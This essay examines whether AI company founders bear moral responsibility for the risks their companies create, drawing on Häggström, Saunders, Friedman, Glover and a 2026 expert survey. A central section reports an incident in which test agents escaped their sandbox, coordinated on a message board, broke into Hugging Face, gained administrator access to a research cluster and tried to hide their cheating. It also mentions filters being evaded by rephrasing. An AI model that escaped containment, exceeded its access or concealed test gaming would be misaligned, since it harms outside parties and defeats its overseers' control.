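# Founders' moral responsibility for AI safety, and how far companies can build it into hiring and business decisions

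## Who the founders are and what they are being asked to do

The ethics of founding an artificial intelligence (AI) company concerns what founders owe to the people their products may harm. The subject draws attention because several of the best-known founders say publicly that AI could do grave damage while continuing to build it. A founder starts a company and chooses its purpose, first employees, ownership structure and investors. Founders often make these choices when the company has only a handful of people and no product, and the choices constrain whoever runs it later. Employees can hold managers to a written purpose. The first employees choose the next ones, and tend to choose people who share their level of concern about AI's risks. Ownership determines who can dismiss the chief executive. Investors expect a return, and it is hard to change that expectation once they have invested.

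### Frontier developers and start-ups

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. A model is a trained program that takes in text or images and produces an answer or an action. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts. Few companies can afford that. An AI start-up is a young, usually small company that sells an AI product, often built on another company's model. An example would be a five-person firm whose software ranks job applications for employers.

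Software that ranks job applicants and frontier AI models put different people at risk. If the ranking software scores foreign qualifications wrongly, it does a real injustice to applicants, who never chose the product and may not know that an employer used it. But the harm is mostly limited to the software's users and the people it ranks. A frontier model that can break into computers, or guide someone through making a pathogen, may endanger people who have no connection to the company.

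The distinction isn't strict. Frontier developers also sell chatbots, which can hurt their users in all the ordinary ways. And a start-up can harm outsiders if it gives an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself) too much freedom inside a customer's systems. Start-up founders also have fewer options, since they usually can't retrain the model underneath their product. But they do control what the product is for, who they sell it to and how much checking they do before the sale.

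### What can go wrong, and what a safeguard is

A safeguard is any measure, from training methods to limits on access, that makes harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Which safeguard helps depends on the kind of harm.

Misuse is harm that a person intends and an AI system helps to cause. Recorded cases include scams, blackmail, sexual images made without consent, and cyberattacks. At a US Senate hearing in September 2026, an executive of the industrial security firm Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that controls the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). AI developers can add their own safeguard,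 a filter that spots such requests and blocks them. Filters have improved, but Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get past them by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps.

Loss of control means an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. One safeguard is a monitor, a separate program that reads a model's written reasoning while it works and alerts a person if the model seems about to do something forbidden. People in the field disagree widely about how bad this risk is. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on steering and controlling future AI systems, puts the chance of human extinction over the next decade at more than 10%, according to Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?* Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, expects companies to be able to prevent the failures seen so far. Brumfiel (2026),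 in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, describes this as the view that AI is an engineering problem. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities needed for a true loss of control.

Everyday use of AI can cause harm even without a criminal or a runaway machine. A chatbot may invent a fact that somebody relies on. A lonely person may come to depend on an AI companion and see friends less often; companion apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness. As a routine safeguard, the firm that ranks job applications might test its software before selling it, by running it on pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. Most start-up founders will meet this kind of risk long before any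 other, but it is easy to overlook in debates about frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias and privacy from their 2026 edition, which they narrowed to risks from the most capable systems.

### How the three developers began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the oldest of these companies, in London in 2010, aiming to build AI that would be useful for almost anything. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. The clearest early sign of the company's own concern for safety was an ethics board it set up after Google bought it in 2014, though both companies declined to say who sat on it. DeepMind's executives then spent years seeking more autonomy from Google. That effort ended in 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain team to form Google DeepMind.

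In OpenAI's first public statement (OpenAI, 2015), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of its founders, wrote that the damage human-level AI could do if built or used incorrectly was as hard to imagine as the benefit. They proposed a leading non-profit laboratory that would be free to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, and its funders committed $1 billion, which turned out to be far too little. OpenAI later explained that it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so it created a company in which investors could earn a capped return.

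That first statement has changed since its release. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced it the day it came out, with the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording. On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible", without "safely". One missing word is poor evidence that OpenAI's views changed, but it does illustrate how little a founding statement binds anyone.

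Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Amodei left specifically to take a more safety-focused approach, according to Bond's *AI CEOs call for industry slowdown* (2026). Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company" when it announced the $124 million in funding.

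DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic got some of their funding from the same people. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round, had been an early investor in DeepMind. Musk and the investor Peter Thiel had also put money into DeepMind before they backed OpenAI. Whatever these founders and funders intended, their concern for safety has so far coincided with an increase in the number of frontier developers.

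### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026).

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions away from the outside world. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents stuck on those tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, where their search for answers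 led them to Hugging Face.

Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later described the scale of the incident to senators. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. According to Painter, the agents also spent days trying to conceal their cheating. Many of them already had the right answers and carried on only because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

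The damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no tampering with its public models. OpenAI began shutting the tests down after a security alert on 19 July, so this was not a full loss of control. By then, though, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. That is much closer to losing control than one would have expected from the judgement Bengio and colleagues published five months earlier.

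The break-in at Hugging Face by software agents became an argument about founders because of the human decisions behind it, many of which OpenAI described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had run the test without the protections it uses for its public products. There is a good reason to leave some of them off, since a developer that wants to know the worst a model can do has to let it try. That reason is much weaker for monitors, which only watch, but OpenAI had not switched those on for this test either. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

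There had also been warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who dealt with it did not understand what the messages meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI concluded that the incident "should never have occurred" and has promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. Such rules distribute authority within the company, and its founders made the first decisions about how to do that.

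Critics went further and blamed the leadership directly. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) called the incident a foreseeable failure that followed from a series of company choices that "presumably landed on Altman's desk". This is an inference, as OpenAI's account does not establish that Altman, a co-founder and its chief executive, approved the conditions of the test. Outside investigators could not settle the matter either. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and the missed warning in May falls outside those dates.

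Politicians put their questions to Altman by name. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, wrote to him on 9 September that OpenAI had been "reckless" to go on testing after it detected rogue behaviour, as quoted in Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked him to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to judge the risks of OpenAI's models, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic had also disclosed that its own models had three times got out of test environments and into other systems. That prompted Representative Lori Trahan to say, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," as quoted in FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*.

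By September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest, the question had widened well beyond one faulty sandbox. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asked why people are building something they think might destroy the world.

### Blame, duty and legal liability

Moral responsibility means being answerable for a harm or a risk, and it includes both blame and duty. Blame concerns the past, such as who left the monitors off, or who saw the warning in May and what they did about it. Duty concerns what to do next, such as repairing the sandbox, telling those affected, or holding back a model until the repairs work. Blame and duty often fall on the same person, but they needn't. If OpenAI had hired a new chief executive in August 2026, that person would have borne no blame for what happened in July but would still have had a duty to prevent a repeat. A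 founder who has left a company may be to blame for how it works but can no longer change it.

Legal liability is separate from both, since someone may do wrong without breaking the law. It concerns whether a court can make someone pay, stop or face punishment. Hawley put it in lay terms as "if you break it, you pay for it." Existing law is more complicated, as Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained around the same hearing. State law allows claims for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. Criminal law usually depends on what a human being intended, so it is hard to apply when nobody intended the attack. Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability for cases where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. A company would then pay whether or not it was at fault, even for an accident that no reasonable care would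 have prevented.

On 29 September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the incident under California's computer-access law. It is seeking a court order to keep the company and its agents out of other people's systems, not damages. Liu reported that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious. Whoever wins, the court will have ruled on unauthorised access to computers, not on whether OpenAI's founders were right to build such models or what they owe the public now that they have.

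Two questions remain. Do founders of AI companies have a moral duty to do more than the law requires to reduce the risks they create? If they do, can anyone make a company act on that duty when doing so takes money, time or staff?

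## The argument that founders are responsible for the risks they create

Any duty that goes beyond the law needs a moral argument behind it. The usual one has five premises:

1. Founders contribute causally to the risk.
2. They know about the danger.
3. They could act otherwise.
4. They profit from taking the risk.
5. They impose it on people who have not consented.

If all five premises hold, founders are responsible for the risk. They deserve blame if they handle it carelessly, and they have a duty to reduce it before anyone gets hurt. Some of the premises matter more than others.

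Founders differ from bystanders because they contribute to the risk. Anyone who can easily prevent a disaster may have some duty to do so, but people who helped create the danger owe more, just as a driver who knocks over a cyclist owes more than a passer-by does. Founders contribute by raising the money, setting the purpose and hiring the people who train the models. A founder whose company's models were far too weak to hurt anybody would not have helped create the danger, and would owe only what everyone else owes.

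Knowledge of the risk makes the difference between an accident and recklessness. A founder who could not have foreseen a harm may still have to help repair it, but it would be unfair to blame them. The heads of frontier developers can't plead ignorance. Altman has called superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes this remark alongside a similar one from Musk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) notes that Dario Amodei has put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent, and that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement on extinction from AI.

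Some people think these warnings are mostly salesmanship. An opinion piece in Salon in September 2026 pointed out that Altman had warned energy utilities about AI attacks on the grid while offering them OpenAI products. If the founders don't believe their own warnings, they may be able to deny that they knowingly risked lives, but only by admitting that they misled the public about the danger.

The third premise matters because someone who has no alternative has an excuse. Nobody has to found an AI company, and those who do can release models more slowly, test them for longer or leave the monitors on. A founder who argues that refusing would be pointless, because someone less careful would build the same thing, concedes that they could refuse.

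The argument probably doesn't depend on founders making a profit. A taxi driver who runs red lights on a day off is as reckless as one with a paying passenger, and OpenAI's founders didn't escape responsibility by starting it as a non-profit. But profit is a reason for founders to pay to repair the harm, since they collected the gains, and a reason to distrust their own estimate of the risk.

The argument depends on the premise that the people put at risk have not consented. If they had, a founder's gamble might be foolish but would wrong nobody. A mountaineer who understands the danger and hires a guide anyway has little complaint against the guide if the weather turns bad. AI products vary a lot in how much consent they involve. Chatbot users have given some, although few of them know much about the risks. Job applicants ranked by an employer's software have usually given none, and the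 same is true of almost everyone whom a catastrophic failure of a frontier model would kill.

### Häggström's taxi driver

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström then turns to Altman, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release OpenAI's GPT-5.

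He thinks each of three differences between the cases makes Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. The passenger knows the odds, but nobody has a reliable estimate of them for a new AI model. Altman's case puts eight billion lives at risk instead of four. And Altman, unlike the driver, doesn't ask the people whose lives he risks.

The point about asking is the most convincing. The larger stakes are less clear-cut because the benefits are larger too, and a useful product for many millions of people is worth much more than five minutes. Not knowing the odds is a reason for caution only if they might plausibly be bad. No catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5, but that doesn't vindicate the decision, because a driver who clears the gap was still reckless to try. However, the comparison does depend on the model having a real chance of causing a catastrophe, and 1% now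 looks far too high for GPT-5. Häggström answers that developers should have to show the risk is small before they release a model, and that they haven't done so.

He also warns against judging each release separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole. If developers instead accepted a 2% chance for each new model, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or about 49%.

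Consent is harder to apply than the taxi example suggests. In medicine, informed consent means that a patient who understands the risks can refuse. If everyone on Earth could refuse a new technology, one objector could stop any large project. If they can't refuse, it is wrong to call the procedure informed consent, according to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Häggström cites. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

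No founder can organise a vote of everyone their company puts at risk, and majority consent would still let a majority risk the lives of a minority. Founders can take more modest steps, such as publishing what the company knows about the danger and accepting oversight by bodies that answer to voters.

### A one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone

Expected value is a common way of comparing risks. It multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the sum is:

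8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths

A one in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, roughly the population of New York City. Even at one in a million the figure is 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he won't condemn a risk on this calculation alone. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can produce absurd advice, and decision theorists have argued for decades about when to trust the result. The problem is less pressing at one in 1,000, since people routinely insure themselves against less likely events.

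Ethicists who put weight on consent also object that expected value adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. By that method, a founder who expects a model to save nine million lives may accept eight million expected deaths without asking anyone. A doctor who reasoned this way and secretly enrolled patients in a dangerous trial would wrong them even if the trial saved more people than it killed, because the doctor had no right to risk their lives without their consent.

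A strict ban on exposing people to risk without their agreement, though, would rule out ordinary life. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk they haven't agreed to. Most people accept this because drivers are often pedestrians too, the risks are small, and everyone involved can vote on the traffic laws. The founder of a frontier developer has a weaker case on each of these grounds. The public imposes no comparable risk in return, the danger may be large, and people in most countries have no vote on the laws that govern the company. So eight million is a fair measure of how serious the risk is, but it is a mistake to assume that large enough benefits would justify imposing it.

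### Saunders's rules for people who might be wrong

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI after three years on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than the people supervising them. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he starts by distrusting his own judgement, because the scientists who built the atomic bomb had plausible arguments that they were preventing something worse. He therefore wants rules that limit the damage when the person following them has misread the situation.

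Two of Saunders's eight principles concern imposing risk. One is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority available. At the very least, the decision should include people whose wealth or power doesn't depend on it. Saunders would not leave the decision even to honest builders, because people who have spent years making something struggle to think critically about its dangers.

The other is never to impose a significant risk on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms wouldn't be enough, he writes, but ten times might be, if the company examined both with equal rigour and independent reviewers checked its case. He ranks a mathematical proof of safety as the best evidence, though it is probably impossible, followed by a safety argument that scientists broadly accept and that is backed by testing, then testing alone, and finally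 "vibes". Where a catastrophe is possible, he thinks it unacceptable to patch a dangerous behaviour that nobody understands. Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, and he says a one-in-1,000 chance of that would probably have been too high.

Häggström concludes that the leading companies are acting impermissibly. But Saunders would let a company go ahead if it had good enough evidence. His tenfold margin is tentative, and it wouldn't restrain a founder who expects to cure ageing and so can claim almost any benefit. His requirement for outside review protects better. Saunders began writing the principles after a senior OpenAI executive asked him, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release a model at the company's highest risk level. Under those principles, the executive's own conviction would not be enough to justify the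 release.

### Friedman and the duty to make money

*The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits* (Friedman, 1970) gives the classic argument against asking companies to do more than the law requires. An executive works for the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible. If the executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law demands or the company's interest justifies, the money comes from shareholders, customers or workers. Friedman likens this to levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which is a job for elected governments. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who holds back a profitable model for the public's sake is spending investors' money on a cause they did not choose.

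Founders are in a different position from the hired manager Friedman had in mind. He wrote that only people have responsibilities, and that a proprietor who gives up profit is spending his own money, which he has a right to do. A founder who still owns the company is close to being a proprietor. Founders also choose their investors and can tell them in advance that safety may cost money. Investors who then buy shares have little reason to complain that their money was spent on safety without their knowledge.

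Friedman's rule also has limits, since executives must respect the law and "ethical custom" and compete without deception or fraud. Boise State University's *Part 4*, a textbook chapter on duties in business, observes that this is a large concession. If companies must be ethical, the remaining disagreement is mostly about what ethics requires.

Friedman also defended markets on the ground that all cooperation in them is voluntary, so anyone who doesn't benefit can stay out. People can't opt out of a pandemic that a model helped to start. But people who live near a factory can't opt out of its smoke either, and Friedman still left pollution to governments. A strict follower could therefore say that founders need only obey the law until it changes. However, Friedman objected to executives making public policy because nobody elected them, and the same objection applies to founders who decide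 that a risk of mass death is worth running.

### Many hands, and Wiener's refusal

A frontier model is the work of hundreds of people, along with chip makers, data suppliers and investors. When it does harm, each of them can say that their part made no difference. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how it arises within and between organisations, and how the people involved blame one another, the AI system or its users. Engineers often take responsibility only for the components they directly control, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which draws partly on earlier interviews. The missed warnings before the Hugging Face incident fit this description fairly well.

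When many people contribute to a harm, each can be responsible even if no one's contribution was essential. If ten people push a car off a cliff when six would have been enough, none of the ten was essential, but all of them did it. Adding an eleventh wouldn't make the others innocent. Founders also have less claim than their engineers to the excuse that many people were involved, because they decided who reports to whom and who can stop a test. If responsibility inside the company is so scattered that no one acts on a warning, that is partly the founders' doing.

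Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, faced the problem as a minor contributor. During the Second World War he had developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers. Wiener refused in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made it clear that to provide scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act".

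Wiener admitted that by refusing he could "only protest pro forma", because the government owned the paper and the researcher could get it elsewhere with enough effort. He still would not take part in bombing defenceless people, and he did not expect to publish any future work that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage. He made the letter public so that other scientists could think about what they would do in his place.

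Wiener's letter is a good precedent for the view that people are responsible for their own contribution even when it isn't decisive. It is weaker support for the idea that founders should refuse to build AI. Wiener believed that guided missiles had no practical use except to kill civilians indiscriminately, whereas AI clearly has other uses. He also gave up much less by declining to send one paper than a founder would by closing a company.

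### Leaving it to users or governments

Founders sometimes argue that the main burden lies with the people who misuse their products, or with the governments whose job is to protect the public. A criminal who uses a chatbot for blackmail is certainly to blame, but that doesn't excuse a developer who could have blocked the request and didn't bother. Ordinary users often can't see the danger. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, suppliers may not realise they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when products from different companies work together.

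The best evidence on how experts divide responsibility comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025.

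The experts scored each group from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 or 3, even though the experts rated them among the most vulnerable. One participant held governments even more responsible than companies, and another wanted the emphasis on "upstream" developers. Overall, though, the panel did not treat the responsibility of governments as a reason to excuse developers.

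These scores are limited evidence of founders' responsibility, partly because they rate companies. Each score also combines whether a group ought to act, whether it is able to and whether it causes the harm, so a 5 may partly reflect skill and money. Only nine of the 227 participants who gave their type of employer worked for a frontier developer, and people who volunteer for such surveys may worry about AI more than most. A panel's agreement can't prove a moral claim, but it makes it harder for founders to say that nobody in the field expects them to act.

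Saeri and colleagues also warn of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share responsibility and none of them ends up with it. Developers can make that more likely by lobbying. Saunders criticises Anthropic for getting California legislators to drop a proposed state body, the Frontier Model Division, from SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models. Anthropic had objected that the division's mandate was too vague and that the division might harm start-ups and independent developers. Saunders accepts that it might have worked badly but thinks Anthropic should have proposed something better. Founders who oppose a regulator without offering an alternative are poorly placed to say that safety is the government's job.

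### The cost of delay

Delaying superintelligence can also cause deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped draw attention to extinction risk from AI, now makes the strongest case for building it quickly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. When he counts only the interests of people now alive, Bostrom finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best plan is to move fast and then pause briefly near the end. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted Bostrom's line that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*.

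About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.78% of eight billion. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, then on a simple count of lives a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. By this count, someone who puts that chance at 10% should favor the delay if they believe a year of safety work would remove a twelfth of the risk, while someone who puts it below 0.8% should want no delay. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how dangerous the technology is and how much extra time would reduce the danger, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

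In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to the whole approach. He reports that some of Bostrom's settings favour launching immediately even at a 95% chance of disaster, and he doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom's paper also does not discuss consent, though a surgeon needs the patient's permission. Häggström would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom himself cautions that an overall judgement would depend on factors he leaves out, including the interests of future generations, who would never exist if the gamble failed.

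Even if founders do have a duty to pursue cures, they needn't pursue them at full speed. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, accepts that superintelligence is coming but wants to delay it until 2040 so that the world has time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). People who argue for restraint should still admit the harm it can do, as Matuschak (2023) does in *Ethics of AI-based invention*. He would not work on self-driving cars until displaced drivers have better protection, but he says he dislikes that conclusion because so many people die on the roads.

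### When the model belongs to another company

Andy Matuschak, who designs experimental software, is in a position close to that of a start-up founder. He wanted to build a reading program on top of other companies' models. One acquaintance told him not to worry, since he was "just not that important". Matuschak mostly agreed about his direct effect, but he thought his indirect influence was larger. Young designers copy his work, and successful products attract investors who push the field to move faster. He decided to publish AI systems only if they seemed likely to bring significant social benefit, to avoid hype, and to give the public some say in whether his first system went ahead. A founder who answers to investors would find some of this difficult, especially avoiding hype.

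*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The five-person firm whose software ranks job applicants contributes very little to extinction risk, perhaps no more than the fees it pays its supplier, and it can't retrain the supplier's model. Its founder therefore has very little responsibility for that risk compared with Altman or Amodei.

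For unfair rejections, however, the founder has nearly the whole duty that the five premises describe, regardless of who trained the model. The firm chose to use the model for hiring, sells the product to employers and can test the rankings before anyone relies on them, and the applicants haven't consented. The duty would grow if the firm moved into riskier work, such as selling an agent with wide access to its customers' systems.

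The start-up's weakness is that its supplier may not tell it how the model was trained or where it fails. The founder therefore also has to question the supplier, test the product independently and tell customers what remains uncertain. If the supplier won't say how its model treats foreign qualifications and the start-up's own tests can't show this, the founder can still decline to sell the product for ranking people with such qualifications.

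## The defence that someone less careful would build it anyway

Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, could think of only two reasons to build something you believe might wipe out your species. You might expect it to make you immortal if it doesn't kill you, or you might think somebody else will build it if you don't. AI founders rely heavily on the second reason. The counterfactual defence is the claim that building a risky technology is permissible because someone less careful would otherwise build it. A founder can accept every premise of the argument for responsibility and still use this defence, since it concerns what would happen if they refused to build the technology.

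Anthropic's founders have made the most serious attempt at this defence. The company's constitution for Claude, which sets out how its models should behave, describes its position as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to people who care less. Dario Amodei has talked about Anthropic becoming "the pre-eminent company" so that it can "pull the ecosystem along with us". In June 2026 the company wrote that slowing down could make everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes the last two remarks and calls the logic circular and unfalsifiable.

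Anthropic's founders claim that their joining the race makes the world safer, which goes further than the lazy version of the defence, that joining makes no difference. A careful developer can study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, which outsiders can't easily access. It can show rivals that a safeguard works without ruining the product, and politicians may listen to it because it knows the technology. If all this is true, a founder who stays out avoids complicity but leaves everyone else less safe.

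The defence also seems right that a reckless rival could succeed. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the examples of Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX before crashes that killed 346 people. Both are still very large companies. But if cutting corners helps a company compete, a careful company will be tempted to do it too.

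### When joining the race lowers the risk

Let R be the chance of a catastrophe if the founder stays out. The new company's better practice, and its influence on rivals and governments, lower that chance by some amount, s. The extra competition raises it by some amount, a, because every company moves faster and tests less. Then:

risk after entry = R − s + a

Entry lowers the total risk only if s is larger than a.

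Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of AI killing everyone is 10% without the new company. The company's safeguards and influence lower the risk by 1 percentage point, but its entry speeds up the race, which raises the risk by 2, so the total becomes 11%. With eight billion people alive, the extra percentage point amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which the founder has caused even though the company is the most careful in the industry.

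The answer also depends heavily on how optimistic the founder is. A founder who believes that s is 3 points and a is 1 will expect to reduce the risk to 8%. But nobody can estimate either number to within a factor of two, and if s is actually half what the founder believes and a is double, the risk rises to 10.5%.

### What evidence there is

The best evidence for a large s is probably Anthropic's influence. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay saying that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Altman and Musk quickly agreed and Hassabis signed on, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. A professor probably wouldn't have got that response. But agreeing is easy, and the essay came out four days after an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest, when all these companies were under pressure. The resignation may therefore explain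 part of the response.

The evidence that Anthropic's own practice is much safer than other companies' is mixed. Joe Benton, who left its safety team in late August, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Anthropic is partly lucky not to have had an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic says it builds models with "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", but TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that the company refused to let the UK's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release. If Anthropic justifies its existence by being more careful than others, it should want outsiders to check that it is.

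The harm, a, is even harder to estimate. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, where many of them would presumably have gone on building models, so to some extent they moved talent between companies instead of adding to it. But if OpenAI became less careful after they left, that also counts toward a, as does the pressure on rivals. Benton thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would hurt them too much. Another strong competitor very likely makes this worse, though nobody has measured by how much.

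Founders can also reuse the defence indefinitely. OpenAI's founders, and later Anthropic's, took the existing companies as given, and each new company became another rival that the next founder could cite.

Comparing only entering and staying out also ignores other uses of the same people and money. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, recorded by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said that companies continue partly because they think "If we don't do it, somebody else will." He thinks they wrongly assume that nobody can stop the race. He pointed to computer chips as a way to stop it, because no company could keep up the current pace without huge numbers of them. If he is right, a founder should compare entering with spending the same effort on restraining all companies.

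### Why founders are poor judges of this

Founders have some advantages here, because they know their own models and often know their rivals personally. They also seem to be sincere. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* points out that many leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and dates Amodei's first discussions of the danger to 2013.

But a sincere estimate can still be wrong. A founder who decides that a exceeds s has to give up a fortune and the most interesting work of their life. Even people with less at stake avoid such conclusions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who led the *International AI Safety Report*, admits that he played down colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm.

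A selection effect would also operate even if every founder were honest. Suppose twenty people each consider starting a careful AI company, and that doing so would cause slightly more harm than good. Their estimates will vary, and those who start companies will tend to be the ones who overrated the benefits. A founder should therefore lower their own estimate of the benefits, and ideally show it to people who looked at the same facts and decided not to start a company.

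### "It makes no difference whether I do it"

Philosophers have long examined the crude version of this defence, that one person's participation makes no difference. Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* describes a hundred armed bandits who raid a village of a hundred people and each eat one villager's lunch. The following week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say that he harmed nobody, but the villagers still go hungry.

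Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm. The same reasoning applies to a founder whose company speeds up the race by an amount too small to detect. If enough companies do that, the world loses years it could have used to work on safety.

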